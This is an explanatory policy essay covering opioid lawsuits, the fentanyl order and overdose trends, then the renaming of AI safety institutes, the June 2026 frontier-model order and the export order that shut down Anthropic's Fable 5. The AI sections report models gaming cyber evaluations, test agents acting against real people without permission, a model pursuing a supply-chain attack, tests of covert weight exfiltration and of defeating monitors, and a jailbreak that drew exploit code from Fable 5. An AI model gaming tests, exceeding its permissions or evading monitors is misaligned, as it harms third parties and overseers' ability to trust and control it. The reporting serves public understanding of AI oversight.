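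Lawyers for states, cities and counties argued that drug companies had created a nuisance on a much larger scale by flooding communities with pills, and that they should pay to address the addiction that followed. This suited governments better than an ordinary injury claim because a county could sue over the whole supply of pills, without tracing each death to one company's product, and could ask for money to run treatment programmes.

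Public nuisance claims were central to some 3,000 government lawsuits by 2021, Miller reported in *Oklahoma court overturns $465M opioid ruling against Johnson & Johnson* (2021). The federal courts sent the cases of thousands of local governments and Native American tribes to one judge, Dan Polster in Cleveland. Polster chose a few of them as "bellwethers", early trials that test the arguments and help both sides estimate what the remaining cases are worth. In one, a jury decided that the pharmacy chains CVS, Walgreens and Walmart had created a public nuisance in Lake and Trumbull counties, Ohio. The resulting judgment was $650 million.

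Oklahoma brought its case in state court. In 2019, after a 33-day trial without a jury, Judge Thad Balkman ordered Johnson & Johnson (J&J) to pay $465 million for one year of the state's plan to deal with opioids. The state had asked for 20 years of funding, about $9.3 billion. In November 2021, the state's supreme court ruled 5 to 1 that J&J owed nothing.

The judges first found that J&J had not violated a public right, which is a right to something people share and can't divide, like air, water or a highway. Patients each took their own pills, so the court saw many private injuries rather than a shared one. Borrowing an example from an Illinois case about guns, the judges said that if the public had a right to be safe from other people's misuse of a lawful product, it could sue brewers and bars over drunk drivers.

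The second reason was that J&J did not control its drugs after selling them. Wholesalers distributed them, doctors prescribed them and pharmacists dispensed them. The company had sold only 3 per cent of the state's prescription opioids, but Balkman had made it pay for the harm done by all of them. Its money also could not abate the nuisance, since addiction would continue after J&J had paid. The 3 per cent figure is a good argument against the size of the award but a weaker one against the claim itself, because J&J did control its marketing, which Balkman had found false and misleading.

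Finally, the judges worried that a manufacturer might have to answer for its products forever, because product liability claims in Oklahoma expire after two years but nuisance claims have no such limit. They agreed with a federal court that nuisance law without limits could become "a monster that would devour in one gulp the entire law of tort" (civil wrongs).

The Ohio Supreme Court reached a similar result in December 2024, but on the basis of a state statute, and put the $650 million judgment in doubt (Smyth, 2024). In 2002 the court had let Cincinnati sue gun makers for public nuisance. State legislators responded by amending the statute, and from 2007 its definition of a product liability claim included "any public nuisance claim" over the sale of a product. According to Court News Ohio's *Public Nuisance Lawsuits Cannot Be Pursued Against Pharmacies Selling Prescription Opioids*, the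 majority read the new definition as abolishing the counties' claim. Two justices partly disagreed because they thought the statute covered only claims for compensation, and the counties wanted money for future treatment.

A law shaped in large part by a fight over guns determined which description of the opioid epidemic an Ohio court could accept. Lawyers suing chatbot makers also have to find a legal category for harm caused by a lawful product.

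### What the companies agreed to

Most of the big companies paid anyway. J&J and the three largest distributors agreed to a national settlement in July 2021, before the Oklahoma ruling, and the pharmacy chains agreed to theirs in late 2022, before the Ohio ruling. Like doctors after the *Webb* ruling, they had reason to avoid even a case they might win. The distributors and J&J admitted no wrongdoing, according to Fierce Pharma's *Johnson & Johnson, drug distributors finalize $26B opioid settlement*.

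The largest settlement figures are from National Opioid Settlements (2024), the settlements' official website, except Purdue's, which is from WTOP. All but Purdue's are maximums that depend on how many governments take part.

| Company | Amount | Paid over |
|---|---|---|
| McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen (distributors) | $21 billion | 18 years |
| Purdue and its owners | at least $7.4 billion | 15 years |
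| Walgreens | $5.52 billion | 15 years |
| J&J | $5 billion | up to 9 years |
| CVS | $4.90 billion | 10 years |
| Teva | $3.34 billion | 13 years |
| Walmart | $2.74 billion | up to 6 years |
| Allergan | $2.02 billion | 7 years |

WTOP cites an estimate of $57.8 billion for all opioid settlements since 2019. Under the national settlements of 2021 and 2022, states and local governments must spend at least 85 per cent of what they receive on abating the epidemic.

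Purdue's case took the longest to resolve. The company filed for bankruptcy in 2019 and pleaded guilty in 2020 to deceiving regulators and paying kickbacks to doctors. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected an earlier settlement by 5 votes to 4 because it would have protected members of the Sackler family, who owned Purdue, from lawsuits. A bankruptcy judge approved a new plan in November 2025 but conceded that it "is not perfect", as Bloomberg Government reported in *Purdue Bankruptcy Plan, Sackler Settlement Clear Legal Hurdles* (2025).

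The plan took effect on 1 May 2026. The Sacklers are to pay at least $6.5 billion of the money. They received $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, nearly half of which went to taxes. A new company, Knoa Pharma, took over Purdue's factories. It is barred from marketing opioids, and an independent monitor oversees it, according to the California attorney general's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement*.

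### Watching for suspicious orders

The distributors' settlement also created an oversight tool. Federal law already required distributors to watch for suspicious orders (those that are unusually large, unusually frequent or far from a customer's normal pattern) and report them to the DEA. *Injunctive Relief* (2022), the part of the settlement that governs the distributors' conduct for ten years, sets much more specific requirements.

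Before a pharmacy orders a drug such as oxycodone, the distributor must set a threshold for how much of it the pharmacy can buy in a given period. A statistical model calculates the threshold from the pharmacy's past orders, the orders of similar pharmacies nearby, and the pharmacy's size, which the distributor estimates from sales of ordinary medicines. If an order exceeds the threshold, the distributor must block it and report it to any state that wants such reports. The report must give a specific explanation, not just "order is of unusual size."

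Other rules limit the temptation to sell more. Sales staff can't set or adjust thresholds, and their commissions can't depend on targets for controlled drugs. Distributors can't tell a pharmacy how they calculate its threshold or warn it when its orders are getting close. Since a pharmacy could otherwise spread its orders among several distributors, the companies must also send their shipment records to a shared clearinghouse, which state officials can search.

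The thresholds began in July 2022, and Fortune (2023) called them "secret limits". They apply to all prescription controlled drugs, including buprenorphine, an opioid that treats addiction. According to multiple reports described in a letter in the California State Board of Pharmacy's papers, distributors delayed or suspended orders for addiction medicines because of the settlement. When pharmacy regulators asked the DEA about its role, the agency replied that the thresholds come from the settlement, not federal law (DEA, 2026). It had already urged distributors to check that their limits weren't keeping buprenorphine from patients.

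The negotiators agreed that distributors must consider access to addiction medicines before adding a drug to their list of drugs most often diverted to illegal use. But a system that counts pills to catch careless sellers will also flag a pharmacy that starts treating many more addicted patients, because the two can look the same from order volumes alone.

The lawsuits came too late for most of the people who died. J&J promised not to market opioids for ten years, but it had already stopped promoting them by 2015. The Purdue settlement will make 30 million company documents public, which may help historians and future regulators, but it came 30 years after OxyContin went on sale. Patients who can show that prescribed Purdue opioids harmed them, or their survivors, can expect at most about $16,000 each. The other major industry settlements pay individual victims nothing.

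KTVU's *$5.5B judgment against Purdue Pharma paves way for opioid deal* (2026) reports that a judge sentenced Purdue in April 2026 to $5.5 billion in fines and penalties, but that the Justice Department may collect only $225 million so that the rest goes to creditors. Prosecutors charged the company but no individuals in that investigation.

The suits were also mostly about prescription pills, and limits on pharmacy orders can't do much about fentanyl bought from dealers. *US overdose deaths continue decline in 2025*, a summary of federal data, reports that about 47,000 Americans died of overdoses involving opioids in the year to August 2025, and that fentanyl was involved in more than 45,000 of those deaths.

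### Fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction

On 15 December 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Designating Fentanyl as a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (Federal Register, 2025). He wrote that illicit fentanyl is "closer to a chemical weapon than a narcotic", because two milligrams can kill, and that its sale pays for cartels' assassinations and insurgencies. He also warned that enemies could use it in a large terror attack.

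A terror attack with fentanyl is conceivable, but it is a separate danger from overdoses. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an aerosol of related drugs into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 100 hostages died. The hundreds of thousands of American deaths that Trump cited were overdoses among people who took drugs, often without knowing that they contained fentanyl. Dealers sold the drugs to make money and had no wish to kill their customers.

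The order gave work to five departments:

- The attorney general is to pursue traffickers and seek longer sentences.
- The State and Treasury departments are to go after the assets of people and banks that support the trade.
- The Department of War is to add fentanyl to its plans for chemical incidents inside the United States.
- The Department of Homeland Security is to look for smuggling networks with the kind of intelligence that agencies gather on weapons of mass destruction.

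The order also shows how a label can make a legal power available. American law mostly keeps soldiers out of policing, but one statute lets the military help the Justice Department in emergencies involving weapons of mass destruction. Trump told the secretary of war and the attorney general to decide whether fentanyl justified using that statute. Human Rights Watch, in *Trump Labels Fentanyl 'Weapon of Mass Destruction'* (2025), warned that this could lead to militarised law enforcement and abusive military action. The order is still subject to existing law and available funding.

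In February 2025 the State Department had already designated eight criminal groups as foreign terrorist organisations, including the Sinaloa and Jalisco New Generation cartels. The designation makes it a federal crime to knowingly give such a group money, services or other "material support", and requires banks to freeze its funds.

American forces were already attacking boats that the administration accused of carrying drugs from Venezuela when Trump signed the fentanyl order, as Beck noted in *Executive Order Designates Fentanyl as Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025), so the weapon label can't have caused the strikes to begin. The terrorist label came before the strikes and may have helped lead to them, but the administration may also have already wanted to use force and chosen both labels for that reason.

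The head of the DEA, Terrance Cole, called fentanyl "a mass-casualty threat, not a routine narcotics case" in the agency's *Fentanyl Designated a Weapon of Mass Destruction* (2025). Zeale's *Trump designates illicit fentanyl as a weapon of mass destruction* quotes Trump as saying at the signing that 200,000 to 300,000 people die every year. That is much too high, since the federal estimate for deaths from all drugs together was 73,000 in the year to August 2025.

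The order's tasks do not include treatment or naloxone. Nixon had also talked of war, but he put most of his new money into treatment. The order also does not cover lawful fentanyl, which hospitals use as an anaesthetic. J&J made a fentanyl patch for pain, and the Oklahoma judges who ruled for the company described the drug as medicine. Whether fentanyl was treated as a lawful product or a weapon of mass destruction depended on who made it and how it was sold.

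### Naloxone, treatment and the fall in deaths

An opioid overdose kills by slowing a person's breathing until it stops. Naloxone pushes the opioid off the brain's receptors, and breathing usually recovers within minutes. Since 2023 Americans have been able to buy naloxone as a nasal spray without a prescription. But somebody else has to be there to give it, it can wear off before the opioid does, and it doesn't work on cocaine or methamphetamine.

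Test strips, another form of harm reduction, let people check a drug for fentanyl before taking it but don't show how much it contains. For longer-term help, doctors can prescribe buprenorphine, which eases withdrawal and craving and is less likely than heroin or fentanyl to stop someone breathing.

Some of the money for this comes from the lawsuits. Teva agreed to supply up to $1.2 billion worth of generic naloxone spray over ten years, or to pay $240 million in cash to states that prefer it. Half of the $465 million in Oklahoma's plan would have paid for a treatment programme, and only $1.6 million for naloxone and overdose education. Public-health agencies can spend settlement money well, but they cannot make a drug company pay it. They also have little to say about who caused the epidemic, and reversing overdoses does not make street drugs any safer.

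They do have good data on deaths. In August 2026 the CDC (2026) launched a central channel for tracking overdose trends. The drug categories overlap because many people die with several drugs in their bodies, as CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026) explains. In the year to August 2025, deaths involving opioids, methamphetamine-type stimulants and cocaine add up to about 95,000, well above the 73,000 people who died.

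U.S. overdose deaths peaked at 112,418 in the twelve months to summer 2023 (OPB, *U.S. street drug deaths keep dropping*, 2026). In 2024 they fell by 27 per cent to around 80,000, the largest one-year drop on record (Fortune, *Overdose deaths in U.S. have been dropping for over 2 years*, 2026). In 2025 about 70,000 people died, roughly as many as in 2019 (PBS, *U.S. overdose deaths fell again in 2025*, 2026). The latest estimate, for the year to March 2026, is down another 12 per cent (Jennings, *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling*, 2026).

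Nobody has fully explained the fall in deaths. Naloxone and treatment have probably saved many lives, but both were already spreading while deaths were still rising. Street fentanyl may have become weaker or scarcer, or people may have changed how they use it, for example by smoking instead of injecting. It may also be that so many of the people at greatest risk have died that fewer remain. Some of the CDC's newer measures bear on these questions. *Trends in Drug Form at Overdose Death Scenes and in Fentanyl Concentrations* (Donnell, 2026) tracks the form of the drugs found where people died and the amount of fentanyl in urine from January 2023 to September 2026.

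*Causes of the recent rise & decline in US overdose deaths* (Dasgupta, 2026) summarises a Johns Hopkins white paper that considers the rise and decline together and draws parallels with COVID and homicide. Murders also rose sharply in 2020 and later fell. If pandemic disruption contributed to both increases, some of the decline in overdose deaths would have happened under any drug policy.

The record fall in overdose deaths came in 2024, before the government designated any cartel as a terrorist organisation and well before it called fentanyl a weapon, so neither step could have caused it. The first settlement payments did come before the fall, but that doesn't show that the money caused it.

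The fall in deaths has also been uneven. In 2025 deaths dropped by 25 to 30 per cent in Alabama, New York and Virginia. In the year to August 2025 they rose in Arizona, Hawaii, Kansas, New Mexico and North Dakota, and Jennings found 430 counties where they rose in the year to March 2026. Since fentanyl reached the West late, some western counties may be at an earlier stage of the same epidemic. Others may be short of naloxone or treatment, which their health departments could address.

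## AI as a security threat: from safety institutes to security institutes

In 2025 the British and American governments moved toward framing AI as a security issue. Each removed the word "safety" from the name of its small public laboratory that tested frontier models. President Trump similarly put a security label on fentanyl when courts and clinics were already treating it as a corporate wrong and an illness.

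### Britain: a new name for much of the same work

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The mission, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), was to minimise "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The institute would test advanced models, but it would not regulate them, declare any of them safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. Ministers expected the first tests to cover four areas:

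- whether a model helps people commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or make biological and chemical weapons
- effects on society, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation and discrimination
- how easily someone can get round a model's safeguards or steal the model
- whether a model can deceive its overseers, copy itself or resist attempts to intervene

Ministers also considered helping to set up a way for the public to report harm from AI, the kind of tool a health department might propose. At the launch, they promised to examine risks ranging from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*.

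Peter Kyle, the technology secretary in the next government, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025 at the Munich Security Conference. He added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office (the interior ministry) on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. He also announced a partnership with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. The change removed a subject from the institute's work: it "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later Kyle (2025) told the chair of a parliamentary committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes.

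Kyle also said that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. They were largely right. The list of posts in the institute's *Updates on AISI's work* shows that staff were already testing models for cyber, chemical and biological capabilities by May 2024, and no post title from before the renaming mentions bias. Judging by the published work, dropping bias removed a stated aim more than an active programme.

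Peter Kyle supported the new name with evidence from tests the institute had run under its old name. *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* cites the institute's findings that capabilities relevant to national security had clearly risen over 18 months, and that every model it had tested was vulnerable to attacks on its safeguards. Kyle argued that the staff were scientists, not politicians, and did not decide what counts as discrimination. But someone also has to decide how much help with chemistry is too much, and that isn't a purely scientific question either.

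The AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda*, from May 2025, lists six areas: cyber misuse, science that could help make weapons, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Discrimination and privacy are not among them, but manipulation and wider effects on society are. Since the renaming, the institute's researchers have continued to work on both, studying whether chatbots misinform voters, how they persuade people, why they flatter users and how much they speed up office work.

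The institute now gives priority to risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Those criteria clearly cover mass persuasion, but probably not a chatbot that gives women worse career advice than it gives men.

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up the technology department. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, while online safety and disinformation moved to the culture department. Officials who work on hacking are now in a different department from those who work on online content.

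### America: "standards and innovation"

The American institute dropped "safety" from its name but did not add "security". It was part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2024 it dealt with risks to national security, public safety and individual rights, according to ANSI's *Commerce Department Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* (2024).

On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". Most of the tasks the statement gave the centre concerned national security. Its staff would test for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks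 and biological or chemical weapons, compare American models with those of adversaries, and search the adversaries' models for backdoors (hidden ways in) and foreign influence. They would also resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

Lutnick's list leaves out public safety, individual rights and loss of control, though the British institute kept loss of control. The word "demonstrable" may explain that difference, since it is hard to demonstrate that people could lose control of a system before it happens.

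The centre stayed inside NIST and still relied on voluntary agreements with companies. MacKenzie reports in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* that the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. Carvao (2025) argued that in AI governance "language is never neutral", and saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and competitiveness.

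The US AI Safety Institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Its successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept both agreements but renegotiated them to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. A June 2026 draft bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would establish a "Center for AI Security and Innovation" at NIST, keeping the initials but replacing "Standards" with "Security".

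| Question | AI safety, 2023–24 | AI security, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Fast, poorly understood advances in AI | Hostile states, criminals and, in Britain, models that escape control |
| Responsible party | Developers, who should test their models | Attackers, with developers as the government's partners |
| Protected party | The public, including people whom biased systems treat unfairly | The nation, its infrastructure and its citizens |
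| Measure | Dangerous abilities, bias, effects on society | Hacking tasks completed, lead over foreign models |
| Institution | Government scientists | The same scientists, with defence, interior and intelligence officials |
| Tool | Tests, research, perhaps harm reports from the public | Tests, early access, protection of model weights |

### Tests, early access and model weights

Both the safety and security framings call for testing, but a security official tests a model to find out what an enemy could do with it.

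To test a model's hacking ability, the British institute starts with short automated tasks. It had more than 80 of these by May 2025, ranging in difficulty up to roughly the level of a human expert. Testers can run them quickly before a model's release, but the results tend to understate what a skilled attacker could achieve with the model. So the institute also has teams of cyber and AI specialists work with the model directly to find out how much they can get it to do.

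It also runs simulated attacks on "cyber ranges", which are isolated imitations of company and industrial plant networks. A model has to carry out a sequence of steps there, as a real intruder would, rather than solve a single puzzle.

Early in 2024, models completed just over 10 per cent of apprentice-level cyber tasks on average. By December 2025, when the AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the figure was 50 per cent, and one model had completed tasks that usually require ten years of experience. The institute also measures tasks by how long they would take a human. In 2026 it reported that the length of the tasks models could complete alone was doubling every few months, and that the doubling was getting faster.

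These numbers depend a good deal on how testers set up the evaluations. The institute found in July 2026 that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that a model's score changes when testers allow it more computing power, so a tight limit can make a dangerous model look harmless.

The institute's published agenda leaves out the details of its work on biology and chemistry. Kyle said in Munich that in 2024 models had reached PhD level on sets of questions in both subjects, but that doesn't show that a model could help a novice make a weapon. For hacking and other crimes, the institute has planned a more direct test, which compares people who attempt tasks with an AI model to people who have only the internet.

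Early access is valuable because a government that finds a dangerous ability after release has fewer ways to respond. Companies often give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, since testers can learn little about what information a model contains if it refuses to answer. Some testing can take place in classified settings. The British founding paper had already argued that only governments can test for national-security dangers, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge.

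Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and try to remove its safeguards, so protecting them is a natural priority for people who worry about foreign spies. The British institute has tested whether an AI system can copy a model's weights while doing a legitimate job, without another AI system detecting it. It also planned simulated networks with different levels of protection around the weights.

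The security frame also leads to rankings of countries. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly reported that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models on cyber capability. The British institute also estimated that recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. That gap matters a lot to people who fear a rival state, but it makes very little difference to someone who has lost money to AI-assisted theft.

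### Mythos and the order of 2 June 2026

The Trump administration renamed its laboratory almost a year before it issued an order on access to dangerous models. Between the two events, in the spring of 2026, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reported that the model had found previously unknown flaws in major software, some of them decades old, and had exploited a number of them. Within days, senior federal financial officials met the heads of large banks to discuss it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *After Mythos*. The AI Security Institute found a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks in its own tests of the model.

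Trump planned to sign an AI executive order in May but called off the ceremony, saying he "didn't like certain aspects of it". Several technology executives and David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had reportedly objected. Trump signed a narrower version on 2 June (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026).

Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks, decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". The director must consult other officials first, according to the law firm Pillsbury. A developer may ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. It may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order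 Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The government and the developer choose those partners together. Early access is meant to let the people who run critical infrastructure find and fix flaws in their software before attackers have the same model.

These measures are voluntary. The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models, as quoted in the law firm Wiley's *New AI Executive Order Addresses Frontier Models and Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. The compulsory part directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

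Lawyers at Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) called the order "a marked change" from Trump's largely hands-off approach. The same week, Insurance Journal ran a report headlined *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026). Both descriptions are fair, because the government had started asking to see models but had not required anyone to show them. The Commerce Department already had a voluntary testing programme (Insurance Journal, 2026), but the order let the NSA decide which models to include.

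Officials had until 1 August to design the access framework, but Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that they had still not published it by mid-October. Conner called the arrangement a de facto licensing system. Companies have reasons to cooperate with a voluntary scheme if they fear what might replace it. The policy writer Anton Leicht reports that officials told OpenAI to temporarily hold back a series of models. Companies had also seen an export-control order take Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects that once the NSA has four weeks with every new model, it will be able to delay a release just by taking its time.

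### The model as an insider

All of these tools treat the attacker as a person using a model. An accident at the British institute in 2026 doesn't fit that description. During a routine cyber evaluation, AI agents working for the institute's own testers, not for a criminal or a foreign state, took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. The institute later published an investigation into why one model, Mythos 5, had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with something that other people's software depends on.

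Leading AI companies already have internal monitors, and in July 2026 the AI Security Institute published early lessons from its attempts to defeat them. This monitoring treats a model as a possible insider threat, like an employee who might misuse access to important systems. The comparison is practical because banks and armies have long limited what one trusted person can do alone. It also makes the company that uses the model responsible for containing it, while a focus on hostile states does not. But the prospect of dismissal or prison can deter an employee from stealing, and nobody knows of an equivalent that would deter a model.

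### What critics say the frame leaves out

Better tests can't settle how much danger the public should accept. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that no democratic body has decided this for AI, and that companies and AI safety organisations have set their own standards instead. In their view, talk of an arms race with China makes it easier to justify weak standards.

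They contrast this with nuclear power. The engineer Chauncey Starr had worked on the Manhattan Project and developed methods of risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. He suggested limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people, close to the risks of everyday life. Starr thought engineers in a democracy should estimate the risk and let others decide whether to accept it. Engineers can then design systems to meet a numerical limit. For example, the strictest class of safety system must have no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing when it is needed.

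Khlaaf and Myers West don't think tests of general capability can show that a system is safe, because safety depends on how people use it. Aviation officials, for example, certify a particular aircraft design against specific requirements and have no test for vehicles in general. A model could do well on puzzles and still be bad at picking out military targets. Putting commercial models into defence systems also gives attackers more ways in, so an army that hurries to adopt them could end up less secure. Both work at the AI Now Institute, whose *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* raised similar worries about the British institute's defence partnership.

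This criticism fits military buyers better than it fits the British institute, although Khlaaf and Myers West name the institute as an example. Much of the institute's testing checks whether a model would help an attacker, and its founding paper ruled out declaring any model safe. The criticism is stronger when applied to the June order, which sets a threshold for deciding which models the government should look at but none for deciding which it should stop.

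Leicht's objection is about how the frame spread. In March 2025, a few weeks after the British renaming, Leicht's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy of AI Securitisation* found little sign that the United States was really handing AI to its security agencies. Military contracts for AI were small. When Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion private plan to build computing power for OpenAI, he talked almost entirely about civilian uses.

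Prominent people kept predicting a security takeover, and Leicht thought many of them stood to gain from it. Big developers could use close ties with the government to keep out newcomers, and defence contractors could expect more work. Safety advocates hoped that Republicans who wouldn't regulate a commercial product might regulate a strategic one. Everyone else then adjusted to what they thought was coming, which Leicht joked meant quickly renaming the safety institute.

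He feared that officials would dismiss outside experts for not knowing the secret facts, and would declare big decisions too sensitive for public debate. The arrangement would be hard to undo once companies and the Pentagon had built budgets around it. A race between militaries could also lead them to cut corners on safety, creating some of the danger the security frame was supposed to prevent.

By the summer of 2026 Leicht had become much more certain that securitisation was coming. "This will happen", he wrote in *Locked Down*, because the dangers are real and states are powerful. Real dangers make the prophecy a weaker explanation, since a treasury secretary would worry about a model that can break into critical software even without a think tank's prediction. But the British institute was renamed more than a year before Mythos, so the prophecy may explain its new name better than it explains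 Trump's order. Leicht now wants to spread the power by keeping civilian agencies such as CAISI involved, getting Congress to legislate, and building up outside testers who are better at the job than the NSA.

Several proposals in Congress address who should hold that power, including the AI Kill Switch Act, which would give it to the homeland security secretary. In *A Warning for Frontier AI Model Governance*, Fidler and Kristoffersen (2026) welcome the activity but warn that the word "cybersecurity" can become "a substitute for reasoning about hard policy choices". The June order shows why the warning matters. The danger of hacking is a good reason to ask the NSA how well a model can hack, but it doesn't explain why the NSA's director should make the final decision on which models the government sees, or how officials should choose which companies get a powerful product before their competitors.

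### Whether anything else would have moved Washington

The best reply to these critics is that other arguments had failed to persuade this administration. In 2025 Lutnick promised innovators freedom from standards that he associated with censorship. A year later the administration was asking to see new models before release. Leicht himself thought Republicans had very little appetite for regulating a commercial technology. He also says that CAISI, which had seemed near its end, recovered once officials were frightened about security and needed people who could test models.

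Governments have also acted on AI risk when it was framed as a safety issue. Britain founded its institute as a safety institute, and the American safety institute had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI before it was renamed. But those governments were already willing to act. It is more plausible that a reluctant government needs the security frame, and even there that frame led to only a voluntary scheme.

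The dates also suggest that the security frame alone was not enough to produce an order on access to new models. Lutnick had put national security at the centre of CAISI's work by June 2025, but Trump didn't sign such an order until a year later, about two months after Mythos appeared. The model's abilities probably explain the timing. The frame still helps to explain the order's contents, because Trump gave the job of designing the scheme to the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, and the scheme deals with flaws in software. If officials had feared harm to lonely teenagers instead of banks, they would have had little reason to involve the NSA.

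## AI models as controlled exports: the June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after President Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing for AI models, his Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreigner use its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both off worldwide.

The department used export law, which restricts items based on who receives them and which country the recipient belongs to. But the order followed a complaint that Fable 5's safeguards had a flaw, which an American could have exploited as easily as anyone else.

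### From a phone call to a shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing software flaws. Fable 5 was for the public, and Anthropic had equipped it with classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking.

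Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, got past these safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The industry calls such a bypass a jailbreak.

Amazon told Anthropic about the jailbreak. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials on a call already scheduled for 11 June about something else, as Herrera and Nolan reported in *The week that changed AI* (2026). The officials sent him to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who was leading the government's response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading company's models, not only Anthropic's. By the next morning, at least five other companies had also called senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House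 ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable 5. A source at the company described a 1 p.m. call in which Anthropic was given 90 minutes to take down both models and no details of the threat. David Sacks, who advises Trump on technology, posted that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026).

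The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" wherever located, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties if it didn't, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The rule also covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it had cut off all users by 10 p.m.

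### The reasons for the order

The government has said little in public about why it acted. In his letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (Reuters, 2026). Sacks emphasized the bypass instead, arguing that one that lets someone operate a cyberweapon has to be serious.

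Officials had for some time been uneasy about who was using Mythos. They had approved 111 organisations to get an earlier version, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic quickly cut off a telecoms firm when the government asked. The National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The news outlet Semafor reported a suspicion that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos, though Anthropic said the White House never raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

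These are worries about who receives the models, which is what export law deals with. An export order therefore makes some sense for Mythos 5, which Anthropic was giving to a list of named organisations, but much less sense as a response to a jailbreak of a product sold to the public.

Anthropic thought the jailbreak was trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws, which security staff do every day. When Anthropic later gave other models the same task, several weaker ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model from the year before.

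The company had an obvious interest in that result. But Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the Amazon report, told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. The tests are good evidence that this particular jailbreak gave a hacker very little. They don't rule out that someone would have found a worse one, and Anthropic expects that someone eventually will.

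### How a prompt could count as an export

In the ordinary case, a company ships a machine or emails a blueprint abroad, and it needs a licence if the item is sensitive enough. But a foreign engineer can learn what is in the blueprint without anything leaving the country. If a firm in Texas shows her the design, she can take it home in her head. The "deemed export" rule covers her case, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* sets out its terms. It works like this:

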